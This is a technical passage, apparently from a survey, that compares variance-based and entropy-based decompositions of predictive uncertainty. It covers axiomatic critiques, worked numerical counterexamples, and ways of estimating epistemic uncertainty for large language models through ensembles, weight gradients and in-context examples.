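Kirsch concludes that the two epistemic measures roughly agree when each candidate's prediction is close to Gaussian and the noise level is roughly constant. They disagree when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails, or when the noise level varies greatly across inputs.

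### Noise that differs between inputs

Heteroscedastic noise can reverse the ranking even if all the candidates are Gaussian and agree about the noise at each input. Take two inputs:

| Input | E | A | Mutual information (nats) | E after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| Q | 4 | 16 | 0.112 | 3.2 |

Q has four times the epistemic variance of P, but less than a third of P's mutual information. The two formulas rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders whenever one input has the larger E but the smaller E/A.

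Which ranking is better depends on what we want to learn. One observation reduces the epistemic variance by half at P and by only a fifth at Q. But someone who wants to minimise squared errors would care about the absolute reduction, which is larger at Q (0.8, compared with 0.5 at P).

Epistemic variance isn't necessarily the right score for choosing observations, though, because it measures what we would gain by learning the mean exactly, however many noisy observations that would take. The expected reduction in epistemic variance from one observation is E²/(A + E), which differs from both measures. If the noise variance at Q were 100 instead of 16, one observation at Q would reduce its epistemic variance by only 0.15, yet Q would still have the larger E.

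The difference can be large in practice. In Jayasekera and colleagues' heteroscedastic task, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in some regions and 2 in another. If the candidates' means have a standard deviation of 0.05 in a low-noise region, the mutual information is 0.112 nats. For the same mutual information in the noisy region, the means would need a standard deviation of 1, making the epistemic variance 400 times as large.

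Jayasekera and colleagues work out a version of the button game in which the payouts are Gaussian with known noise. If the player starts with almost no idea of a button's average payout, then after k presses E is close to A/k. The mutual information is therefore about ½ ln(1 + 1/k), which depends on the number of presses but not on the noise. If two buttons have noise variances of 1 and 16 and each is pressed ten times, their epistemic variances are about 0.1 and 1.6, but both have a mutual information of about 0.048 nats. The mutual information is the same because the player has the same amount of data about each button, while the epistemic variance is higher for the noisier button because its estimated payout is likely to be further off.

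*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) gives the same relation for networks that output a second-order distribution directly. One output, κ, acts like a count of past observations, and the epistemic variance is the expected noise variance divided by κ.

### Candidates that disagree only about the noise

Suppose two equally plausible models both predict a mean of 0, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. The epistemic variance is zero because the means are equal. The total variance is 5, so the bound on the mutual information is

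$$\frac{1}{2}\ln 5 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\ln 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln 9\right) \approx 0.255 \text{ nats}$$

Numerical integration gives about 0.19 nats. With Gaussian means and equal noise, the epistemic variance would have to be about 45% of the noise variance to give the same value.

This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, since more data would show which model is right. An outcome more than 5 away from zero has a probability of less than one in a million under one model and about 10% under the other. That difference matters to an engineer setting a safety margin, but not to someone who only wants the best single guess, which is 0 under both models.

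To vary the amount of disagreement, Bülte and colleagues fix the mean of a Gaussian and let its noise variance range uniformly over an interval that they gradually widen. As the interval widens, the epistemic variance stays at zero, while their entropy-based measure, an upper bound on the mutual information, rises from 0.0004 to 0.0770. They say the zero epistemic variance violates one of their axioms for uncertainty measures.

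The two aleatoric terms can also disagree about which input is noisier. The pair of models above has a higher average variance than a pair that both predict a noise variance of 4 (5 against 4), but a lower average entropy (1.97 nats against 2.11). Entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so the average entropy depends on the geometric mean of the variances, which is 3 for the first pair. A single model that predicts very large noise can dominate the aleatoric variance, but it has much less effect on the aleatoric entropy.

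### Predictions that are far apart

Two equally plausible models predict means of d and −d, both with a noise standard deviation of 1. The epistemic variance is d², which has no upper limit, but the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of θ, which is ln 2 here, or about 0.69 nats.

| d | Epistemic variance | ½ ln(1 + E/A) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
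| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.31 | 0.69 |

At d = 1 the two bell curves overlap so much that their average still looks like a single bell curve, and the Gaussian formula is nearly exact. By d = 3 a single observation almost always identifies the right model, so moving the predictions further apart adds almost nothing to the mutual information, but the moment-matched value keeps rising. It passes ln 2, the maximum possible mutual information between the outcome and two equally likely models, when d exceeds √3, about 1.73 noise standard deviations.

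For M equally weighted models, mutual information cannot exceed ln M. The moment-matched value passes this limit when E is more than M² − 1 times the noise variance, or 24 times with five models. Far from the data, a small ensemble can reach the limit at many inputs, and mutual information then no longer distinguishes those inputs. With labels, mutual information also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of labels, as Gillis and Trappenberg note. Fitting a single Gaussian to the averaged prediction, as Jayasekera and colleagues do for regression, gives an entropy-based figure without the ln M limit.

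The limit can reverse a ranking even if the noise is the same everywhere. Imagine an ensemble of 100 models with a noise variance of 1. At one input, 99 of them predict a mean of 0 and one predicts 100. At another, the means have a Gaussian spread with variance 1:

| Means at the input | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 at 0, one at 100 | 99 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian spread with variance 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

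Epistemic variance ranks the input with the outlier far above the other input, while mutual information ranks it far below. If the outlier is a glitch, such as an answer with a misplaced decimal point, it inflates the epistemic variance. If it represents a real 1% chance that the other estimates are off by 100, the high variance correctly reflects how large that error would be. Mutual information would be the same if the outlier predicted 1,000 instead of 100.

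### Same mean and variance, different shape

Suppose two equally likely models predict the profit on an investment. Model A gives an 80% chance of making nothing and a 20% chance of making 5. Model B gives an 80% chance of making 2 and a 20% chance of losing 3. Both predictions have a variance of 4 and a mean of 1, and because the means are equal, the epistemic variance is zero. But no outcome is possible under both models, so a single observation would show which is right. The mutual information is therefore ln 2, the highest possible for two models.

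Adding a little Gaussian noise to make the outcomes continuous changes almost nothing. Replacing each model's prediction with a Gaussian, however, removes the disagreement, because both predictions become the same bell curve and the mutual information falls to zero. The entropy split helps here only if the model represents the shape of its predictions.

Guilhoto and colleagues give a geometric example for the total uncertainty. One predictive distribution is spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, and the other over only two short arcs on opposite sides of it. Every point is at distance 1 from the centre, so both distributions have a total variance of 1. If each arc extends 0.1 to either side of its midpoint, the full-circle distribution has 2.75 nats more entropy. On the surface of a sphere, with two small caps in place of the arcs, the gap is 5.3 nats, and it keeps growing with the number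 of dimensions.

Another problem arises when the outcome has two peaks but the model can output only a single bell curve. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google, gives the example of how long people watch a recommended video. The fitted curve centres on the valley between the peaks, where data are sparse, and its variance grows to cover both peaks.

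This affects mutual information more than epistemic variance. Suppose the peaks are at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The candidates differ only in a shift that moves both peaks together and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The epistemic variance is 0.01 whether the candidates are two-peaked or single bell curves. The mutual information is about 0.80 nats for two-peaked candidates but only 0.02 for single bell curves, because a single curve counts the gap between the peaks as noise, which raises A from 0.0025 to about 0.25. Anyone who uses mutual information to choose data would overlook this input because the single bell curve was a poor choice.

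### Labels and rare events

For labels, the counterpart of ½ ln(1 + E/A) is the approximation by Toure and Stephens from the previous section. They derive it by expanding the entropy around the average prediction. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so for a candidate that gives label k a probability of $p_k$,

$$H(p) \approx H(\bar p) + \sum_k c_k\,(p_k - \bar p_k) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(p_k-\bar p_k)^2}{\bar p_k}$$

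where the $c_k$ are the slopes of the entropy at the average prediction. Now average over the candidates. The deviations from the average cancel, so the middle sum disappears, and the squared deviations become variances:

$$I(y;\theta) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p)] \approx \sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k)}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two terms combine into $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p)/(2\bar p(1-\bar p))$. Since $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the total variance of an outcome coded as 0 or 1, the mutual information is about half the epistemic share of the variance. The same holds for Gaussian predictions when E is small compared with A.

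*Subjective Risk Decomposition* proves that both splits are versions of the law of total variance, one using squared distance and the other KL divergence. This gives a general reason for their resemblance, since KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared distance when differences are small.

The extra weight that mutual information gives to rare labels can reverse a ranking. Two models give an event probabilities of 40% and 60% at one input, and 1% and 11% at another:

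| Probabilities | Summed label-wise epistemic variance | Approximate mutual information | Exact mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1% and 11% | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

The first input has four times as much epistemic uncertainty as the second when measured by variance, but slightly less when measured by mutual information, because the second input's two probabilities differ by a factor of 11. If the event is a machine failure, that factor matters more than the difference between 40% and 60%.

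Toure and Stephens prove that a label's epistemic variance can't exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. For a label with an average probability of 1%, this limit is about 0.01 however strongly the candidates disagree, but the label's term in the approximation can reach almost 0.5.

The approximation is least reliable for the same rare labels, so Toure and Stephens check it by computing the ratio of the next term of the expansion, which depends on how lopsided the models' probabilities are, to the term they keep. They treat a ratio above 0.3 as a reason for caution. Suppose nine models give a rare disease a probability of 0.1% and a tenth gives it 10%. The disease's approximate contribution is 0.040 nats, twice the exact value of 0.020, and the ratio is 2.4, so the check catches the error. It would miss the smaller error in the table above, because two equally weighted models always lie symmetrically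 around their average, which makes the ratio zero no matter how far apart they are.

The conditions for agreement and the main exceptions are as follows:

| Condition | Do the epistemic rankings agree? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian candidates with the same noise at every input, and means whose distribution changes only in width | Yes, exactly | The number task |
| Noise differs between inputs | Not if the input with the larger E has the smaller E/A | E = 4, A = 16 against E = 1, A = 1 |
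| Candidates agree on the mean but not on the noise | Not in general, since epistemic variance is zero | Noise variances 1 and 9: 0.19 nats |
| Means form a few distant groups | Not in general, since mutual information reaches a limit | Means ±10: variance 100, 0.69 nats |
| Candidates share a mean and variance but differ in shape | Not in general, since epistemic variance is zero | The two investment models: 0.69 nats |
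| Labels with similar average probabilities and small disagreements | Yes, approximately | 40% and 60% against 45% and 55% |
| Labels with very different average probabilities | Often not, since mutual information gives rare labels more weight | 1% and 11% against 40% and 60% |

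## Which formula behaves as a measure of uncertainty should?

No one can look up the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers can't check the two formulas against it. In the axiomatic method, they instead list properties that any sensible measure should have, called axioms, and for each one either prove that a formula has it or find a counterexample. The conclusions depend on how well the axioms are chosen.

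Bülte and colleagues applied the method to regression. Their 2025 preprint assumes that each candidate θ predicts a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions. The version that Bülte and colleagues published at the UAI conference in August 2026 replaces this class with a more general parametric formulation. The preprint has six axioms and reaches these verdicts:

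| Axiom | Variance split | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| No part is ever negative | Passes | Fails for the aleatoric part and the total |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero only if one candidate is left | Fails | Passes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest under ignorance | Passes if the mean is a linear function of a parameter | Fails |
| Aleatoric uncertainty grows with the noise | Passes | Passes for common families |
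| Epistemic and total uncertainty grow when the candidates spread out around the same average | Fails, since both can stay the same | Fails for the total, which stays the same |
| Epistemic uncertainty doesn't change when all candidates shift equally | Passes if the mean is a linear function of a parameter | Fails |

The preprint concludes that the variance split satisfies more of the axioms and is easier to interpret. But some axioms are more compelling than others, and the preprint's shortcut for computing the entropy terms affects some of the results.

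### Negative values and noise

The entropy split fails the first axiom because differential entropy can be negative. For example, an exponential distribution with rate λ has entropy 1 − ln λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 2.72. Bülte and colleagues add that adding a constant cannot fix this, because aleatoric entropy has no lower limit, and that the total can be smaller than the epistemic part. This is a problem for anyone who reports all three numbers, but it doesn't affect someone who only ranks inputs by the epistemic part, mutual information, which is never negative.

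The axiom on noise is of limited use for comparing the two splits because it defines "more noise" as higher variance, so the variance split can't fail it. The entropy split passes for Gaussian, exponential and gamma predictions, where entropy and variance rise together. For a prediction with two narrow peaks, moving the peaks further apart raises the variance but not the entropy. The two formulas differ on whether this change makes the outcome noisier.

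### Full knowledge and ignorance

The variance split most clearly fails the second axiom, because the epistemic variance is zero whenever the candidates disagree only about the noise.

Ignorance is harder to define for numbers than for labels, because no uniform distribution covers an unbounded range. Bülte and colleagues therefore require that no second-order distribution has more epistemic uncertainty than one with infinite variance. Their counterexample to entropy uses exponential outcomes with an unknown rate. The entropy-based measure assigns 0.37 nats to a Pareto distribution over the rate, which has infinite variance, but 0.52 to an inverse gamma distribution with finite variance. The preprint calculates these values with a shortcut. Numerical integration of the actual mutual information gives about 0.14 and 0.20, which preserves the order.

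However, this counterexample does not favour variance over entropy, because the variance split ranks the two distributions in the same "wrong" order, with an epistemic variance of about 0.07 for the Pareto distribution and 8.4 for the inverse gamma. According to the preprint, the Pareto distribution's heavier tail makes the possible outcomes more dispersed. But a high rate λ puts outcomes close to zero, and the mean outcome, 1/λ, always lies between 0 and 1 in the Pareto case. The preprint's theorem for variance excludes this case because 1/λ is not a linear function of λ.

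A fairer test uses Gaussian predictions with a noise variance of 1. Suppose the posterior puts 99.9% of its probability on a mean of exactly 0 and spreads the other 0.1% over a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The epistemic variance is then infinite, while the mutual information is below 0.01 nats. The entropy split fails the axiom here, but it is hard to say that such a concentrated posterior represents ignorance.

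### Entropy at the average parameter

As a shortcut, the preprint replaces the predictive distribution with a single distribution that has the candidates' average parameters, as in its closed form for ensembles. This makes a difference for numbers but not for labels, because the parameters of a distribution over labels are the probabilities themselves.

The four-model ensemble from earlier has an average mean of 10 and an average noise variance of 2.5. A Gaussian with these parameters has an entropy of 1.88 nats, while the true total is 2.15. The preprint's aleatoric and epistemic terms are 1.77 and 0.51, which sum to 2.28. So although the preprint describes the split as additive, its own terms don't add up to its total. For Gaussian candidates the gap is

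$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mu)}{2\bar\sigma^2}$$

where μ is a candidate's mean and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average noise variance. Here that is 2/5 = 0.4. The gap disappears if all the candidates have the same mean, or if the reference is the moment-matched Gaussian, whose variance includes the scatter of the means. With the true predictive distribution, the terms always add up.

Another drawback of the shortcut is that the average depends on how we write the parameter, even though the predictive distribution stays the same. If two candidates have noise variances of 1 and 9, the average variance is 5. If we instead average their standard deviations, 1 and 3, we get 2, which corresponds to a variance of 4.

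The difference matters in deep evidential regression, a method in which one network outputs a whole second-order distribution through four numbers, γ, υ, α and β. The noise variance σ² follows an inverse gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Given σ², the mean is Gaussian around γ with variance σ²/υ. Bülte and colleagues give these closed forms, which need α to be greater than 1:

| Split | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
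|---|---|---|
| Variance | $\dfrac{\beta}{\alpha-1}$ | $\dfrac{\beta}{\upsilon(\alpha-1)}$ |
| Entropy | $\tfrac12\big(\ln 2\pi e+\ln\beta-\psi(\alpha)\big)$ | $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1\upsilon-\ln(\alpha-1)+\psi(\alpha)\big)$ |

Here ψ is the digamma function, and ψ(α) is close to ln α when α is large. The aleatoric entropy is exact, but the epistemic entropy again uses the average parameters. Their sum exceeds the preprint's total by 1/(2υ).

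No shortcut is necessary in this case. The predictive distribution is a Student's t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, whose entropy has a known formula. Subtracting the aleatoric entropy gives the exact mutual information:

$$I(y;\theta)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac1\upsilon\Big)+c(\alpha)$$

$$c(\alpha)=\big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)\big[\psi(\alpha+\tfrac12)-\psi(\alpha)\big]+\ln B(\alpha,\tfrac12)+\tfrac12\psi(\alpha)-\tfrac12\ln(\pi e)$$

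where B is the beta function. The first term is the Gaussian formula ½ ln(1 + E/A), because the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance is 1/υ. The second term comes from not knowing the noise level, and it shrinks to zero as α grows. For α = 3, β = 8 and υ = 2, the results are:

| Measure | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Entropy at the average parameters | 2.00 | 0.36 | 2.11 |
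| Entropy of the predictive distribution | 2.00 | 0.29 | 2.28 |

The shortcut is very inaccurate when υ is small. At υ = 0.1, its 1/(2υ) term is 5 nats, while the corresponding term in the exact formula is 1.2 nats.

### Spreading the candidates out

The fifth axiom concerns a mean-preserving spread, which scatters the candidates more widely without moving their average. The preprint's total entropy depends only on the average parameters, so the spread doesn't change it. Total entropy therefore satisfies a weak version of the axiom, in which uncertainty must not fall, but violates the strict version, in which it must rise.

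The entropy split still fails when we use the true predictive distribution. Total entropy rises if we add independent scatter to the candidates' means and keep the noise fixed. But if we replace a known noise variance of 5 with equal chances of 1 and 9, total entropy falls from 2.22 to 2.15 nats, because the variance of the outcome is still 5 and a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. The entropy split therefore fails even the weak version. The variance split also fails the strict version, because total variance stays at 5.

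For the epistemic part, the same change raises the mutual information from zero to 0.19 nats and leaves the epistemic variance at zero. Mutual information can also fall under some definitions of a spread. Suppose the candidates' means are uniform between −10 and 10, with a noise variance of 1, and we move each mean to one end or the other in a way that preserves the average. The epistemic variance triples from 33 to 100, but the mutual information drops from about 1.67 nats to 0.69 because only two possible means remain. The preprint's proof excludes this case by treating the added scatter as independent of the parameter, but the original definition for classification allows it.

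### Should a shift matter?

To test the last axiom, Bülte and colleagues return to a Gaussian with a known mean and a uniform range of noise variances, and shift the range upwards without changing its width. The variance measure of epistemic uncertainty stays at zero, while the entropy measure falls from 0.0226 to 0.0010. They call this fall counterintuitive because the candidates still differ by the same amount, and any change should appear in the aleatoric part.

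But the candidates differ by the same amount only in absolute terms. Noise variances between 1 and 2 can differ by up to a factor of two, while those between 5 and 6 can differ by at most 20%. The preprint's formula gives 0.0096 nats for the first range and 0.0007 for the second. Variances in the first range are also easier to tell apart from data. If the true variance is 1, each observation provides on average 0.097 nats of evidence against a variance of 2, compared with only 0.008 nats against a variance of 6 if the true variance is 5.

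When the candidates are close together, a general approximation explains this behaviour:

$$I(y;\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,J(\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

J is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the parameter affects the predicted distribution. For a noise variance σ², J is 1/(2σ⁴), so the same absolute uncertainty about σ² matters less when σ² is large. For a Gaussian's mean, J doesn't depend on the mean, and mutual information satisfies the axiom.

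The failure therefore matters only to someone who cares about absolute differences in the noise variance, for example because their costs are proportional to it. The variance split does not measure those differences either. It passes because its epistemic variance is zero before and after the shift, but it fails when the mean depends nonlinearly on the parameter. For exponential outcomes, the epistemic variance is 0.0625 when the possible rates are 1 and 2, but 0.0003 when they are 5 and 6.

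### The missing axiom on units

Unlike variance, mutual information does not change with the units of measurement, an advantage that none of the six axioms covers. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) calls differential entropy a relative measure rather than an absolute one, and lists its dependence on the choice of variable as a drawback for regression. That drawback applies to the total and aleatoric entropies but not to their difference, which is the mutual information. In the evidential formulas, for example, changing the unit changes β, which appears in both variance terms and in the aleatoric entropy but not in the mutual information.

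Adding such an axiom would make the list contradictory, because no measure of epistemic uncertainty can be independent of units and also satisfy the shift and strict spread axioms. If the measure is independent of units, it must give the same value to a noise variance between 1 and 2 as to one between 5 and 10, because multiplying every output by √5 turns the first into the second. The shift axiom requires the ranges 1 to 2 and 7 to 8 to have the same value too. But 5 to 10 is a wider spread than 7 to 8 around the same average, so the strict spread axiom requires it to have a higher value. Mutual information violates the shift axiom, and epistemic variance violates the strict spread axiom because it is zero for all of these ranges.

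Bülte and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of axioms is open to debate, and they leave scale transformations to future work. They also leave open whether any measure satisfies all of their current axioms. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026) take a more flexible approach using a family of measures based on functions called kernels, and find that different kernels involve different trade-offs.

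### The earlier dispute over labels

The regression axioms are based on a list for classification. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) used that list in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to argue against both parts of the entropy split. Their examples concern a learner's beliefs about the probability of "yes", and they measure entropy in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1.

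Wimmer and colleagues' main complaint is that mutual information measures conflict between candidates rather than ignorance. Suppose a learner knows nothing and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but only 0.28 of that is epistemic. A second learner knows that the answer is either always yes or always no, but not which. It knows more than the first, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The information-gain reading explains both scores, since the second learner would learn everything from one observation and the first would learn rather little.

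They also object to the aleatoric term. For the learner who knows nothing, the true noise could be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit, yet the formula gives 0.72 bits, an average over the learner's beliefs that is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true noise. They also argue against adding the parts at all. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a very noisy outcome. The difference is then at best a lower limit on the noise.

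Sale and colleagues later defended adding the two parts with the penalty argument, which defines epistemic uncertainty as the penalty that knowing θ would remove. The two positions are compatible. If the ignorant learner found out the true probability, they would still face 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, so the number is right as a forecast but unreliable as an estimate of how noisy this particular outcome is.

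Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the data increased, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric part rose, but the epistemic part generally stayed low. The results also depended on how the posterior was approximated. When they showed random polygons to classifiers trained only on rectangles, both parts rose with an ensemble, but almost only the epistemic part rose with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian posterior around a single network. These results are a reason for caution about aleatoric estimates from little data, but they don't favour variance, which the experiments did not include.

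*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included four of the five critics, proposed label-wise variance as a replacement. It also corrected their earlier claim that mutual information can fall under a mean-preserving spread. This can't happen for labels, because a spread leaves the averaged prediction unchanged and KL divergence from a fixed distribution is convex. Spreading out the candidates therefore can't lower their average divergence from that prediction.

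With this correction, the two formulas compare as follows for labels:

| Axiom | Entropy split | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|
| No part is ever negative | Passes | Passes |
| Epistemic part is zero only if one candidate is left | Passes | Passes |
| Epistemic part is highest for a uniform belief | Fails | Fails |
| Epistemic part grows under a spread | Passes | Passes |
| Total grows under a spread | Fails | Fails |
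| Aleatoric part grows when beliefs shift towards equal probabilities | Can fail | Passes |
| Epistemic part doesn't change under a shift | Fails | Passes |

Variance now passes the axiom on full knowledge, because a label's probability determines both its mean and its noise. But the complaint about ignorance still applies. For the learner who knows nothing, a third of the summed variance is epistemic, compared with 28% of the entropy, and the learner who is certain of either yes or no again scores higher. Sale and colleagues say in a footnote that the ignorance axiom is hard to satisfy and controversial. Total variance also depends only on the average prediction, a property that Wimmer and colleagues criticized in total entropy. Sale and colleagues state that variance passes the strict form of the spread axiom, but their proof covers only the epistemic part.

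Variance does better on the two axioms about shifts. Aleatoric entropy can fall when the average probability moves towards one half. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 90% chance that an outcome's probability is 0.42 and a 10% chance that it is 0.99. Raising both probabilities by 0.009 brings their average closer to one half but lowers the aleatoric entropy from 0.891 to 0.888 bits, because entropy falls steeply as a probability approaches 1.

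On epistemic uncertainty, Wimmer and colleagues compare beliefs uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 with beliefs uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. They report that mutual information doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08 bits. The exact values are 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so mutual information does increase, but by much less than they report. The increase is larger close to the edge of the probability range, where beliefs uniform between 0 and 0.4 give 0.068 bits.

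Sale and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should reflect only how much the learner knows, and that moving predictions towards the edge should, if anything, lower it. This is the same disagreement as with noise variances. Near zero, a fixed difference in probability is a larger relative difference and is easier to detect from data. A measure that satisfies the shift axiom must treat a disagreement between 1% and 11% the same as one between 45% and 55%. Toure and Stephens criticize this weakness with rare labels.

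Sale and colleagues found little difference between mutual information and variance when they used each as the epistemic score for detecting unfamiliar images with ensembles of five networks. They measured the probability that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one. For ensembles trained on pictures of clothing and tested with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, this probability was 0.895 with mutual information and 0.882 with variance. For ensembles trained on photographs of objects and animals and tested with house numbers, it was 0.760 with mutual information and 0.761 with variance.

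## What stands in for the unknown parameter when the predictor is a language model?

Both formulas average over θ, but a deployed language model has one set of weights and gives one predictive distribution for each prompt. To use either formula, researchers have to vary something else, and their choice determines what the "epistemic" part measures.

The algebra doesn't restrict this choice. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove that total uncertainty splits into an average part and a remainder for any random quantity that affects the prediction. Their proof covers every concave measure of spread, including entropy and variance. A measure is concave if a mixture of distributions has at least the average spread of its components. So the two parts can add up to the total even if the varying quantity has nothing to do with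 what the model knows.

| What varies | What disagreement between the predictions measures | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How far training leaves the answer open | More training data |
| The weights, slightly | How sensitive the answer is to the weights | More training data |
| The examples in the prompt | How much the answer depends on which examples the prompt contains | More examples in the prompt |
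| The decoding settings | How much the answer depends on the way the software picks tokens | Fixing the settings |
| The reading of the question | How ambiguous the question is | Asking the user |
| The rule behind the examples | How far the prompt leaves the task open | More examples in the prompt |

For the number task from the first section, only the rows about examples and the rule behind them match the statistician's idea of epistemic uncertainty. Retraining the model on more text might improve its guesses at x = −14, but the statistician's uncertainty there comes from a lack of examples near −14.

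### Other models

Walha and colleagues consider ensembles of separately trained networks infeasible for large language models because they require too much computation. Fine-tuning several copies of one model takes less computation but requires access to the weights, which companies often don't give. The copies also share everything they learned before fine-tuning, so their disagreement mainly reflects uncertainty that the fine-tuning data didn't resolve. If every copy has inherited the same misconception, the estimated epistemic uncertainty about it is zero.

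Even a proper ensemble may underestimate epistemic uncertainty when its members are large. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and demonstrates it with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose the means of many networks have variance E. If we put the networks into random groups of M and treat each group's averaged prediction as a single model, the group means have a variance of only E/M. By the law of total variance, the remaining E(1 − 1/M) is now inside the groups' predictions, so the formula counts it as aleatoric. With groups of ten, this reclassifies 90% of the epistemic variance, although grouping the networks adds no information.

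Kirsch found the same pattern in practice with 24 image classifiers. As the groups grew, their mutual information shrank and became slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Mutual information also shrank without explicit grouping. In ensembles of ten networks that classify handwritten digits, making each network wider reduced it while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network averages over many internal parts and so already behaves like an ensemble. As evidence, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, and they disagreed about as much as ten separately trained wide networks. However, the extraction procedure rewarded the smaller networks for being different, so it created some of that disagreement.

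The experiments used toy regression problems and image models, so we can only guess that large language models behave this way. A lower value also doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. In the digit experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. But if the effect extends to language models, low disagreement between two large models could reflect their size rather than their knowledge.

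### Small changes to the weights

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid training more models by estimating how much a prediction would change if the weights changed a little. Let θ* be the model's actual weights and g the gradient, which lists how fast the probability of an answer changes with each weight. For small changes,

$$p(y \mid \theta) \approx p(y \mid \theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The epistemic variance is then approximately $g^\top \Sigma g$, where Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights. For a model with a billion weights, this matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with σ²I, treating the weights as uncorrelated and equally uncertain. The epistemic variance becomes σ²‖g‖², and computing ‖g‖² takes one backward pass.

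This simplification can reverse a ranking. Imagine a model with only two weights, whose posterior variances are 1 and 0.01:

| Gradient | Epistemic variance with the true covariance | Squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.0125 | 0.26 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.0901 | 0.10 |

The answer in the top row depends mostly on a weight that the data determine precisely, so its epistemic variance is small. But if we rank the two answers by gradient norm, it comes out as the more uncertain one.

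Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a better covariance estimate requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Substitute data can introduce their own bias. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories and estimated the covariance from posts on one broad topic at a time. Each estimate understated the uncertainty on its own topic. Treating all weights alike gave a ranking closer to the one from the full data than the single-topic estimates did (a rank correlation of 0.979, against 0.920 to 0.962).

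They also compared the gradient norm with long simulations of the posterior, which are feasible for small networks. On classification problems, the rank correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. On a nonlinear regression problem, the correlation was 0.81, while an approximation that estimated the covariance reached 0.97, so skipping that estimate loses more accuracy when the output is a number. On one classification problem, the agreement was worst for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights, but the language models they used have a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

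Another limitation is that nobody knows σ². We can still rank one model's answers by epistemic uncertainty without it, but we can't tell how large the epistemic part is relative to the aleatoric part. So we can't add the two to get a total, report the epistemic share or calculate ½ ln(1 + E/A). We also can't compare epistemic uncertainty between two models, since each has its own σ².

Uncertainty about the weights is also different from the chance of being wrong, because a model can give a wrong answer that small changes to its weights would not alter. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the gradient norm scored 0.52 at identifying wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance.

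### Other examples and other decoding settings

People who can't change a model's weights can still change the prompt or the decoding settings, which control how the software turns token probabilities into text. *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) varies both. It gives an entropy version and a variance version of the split, and shows how easily the meaning of "epistemic" can change between two formulas.

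In the entropy version, they give the model several sets of examples and collect ten answers for each set by beam search, a decoding method that keeps the most probable partial answers at every step. They use beam search as a substitute for sampling different weights. They then pool each set's ten answers into one distribution. They call the average entropy of these distributions epistemic uncertainty, and the mutual information between the answer and the set of examples aleatoric uncertainty. This reverses the usual naming. They reason that the examples are data, so variation caused by the examples must be data uncertainty. They cite Wimmer and colleagues for using mutual information as an aleatoric measure, although Wimmer and colleagues examined it as an epistemic one.

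The variance version is in an appendix and is meant for models that don't reveal token probabilities. Here they condition on the model's configuration, such as its temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent):

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\Theta}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Theta])}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \Theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

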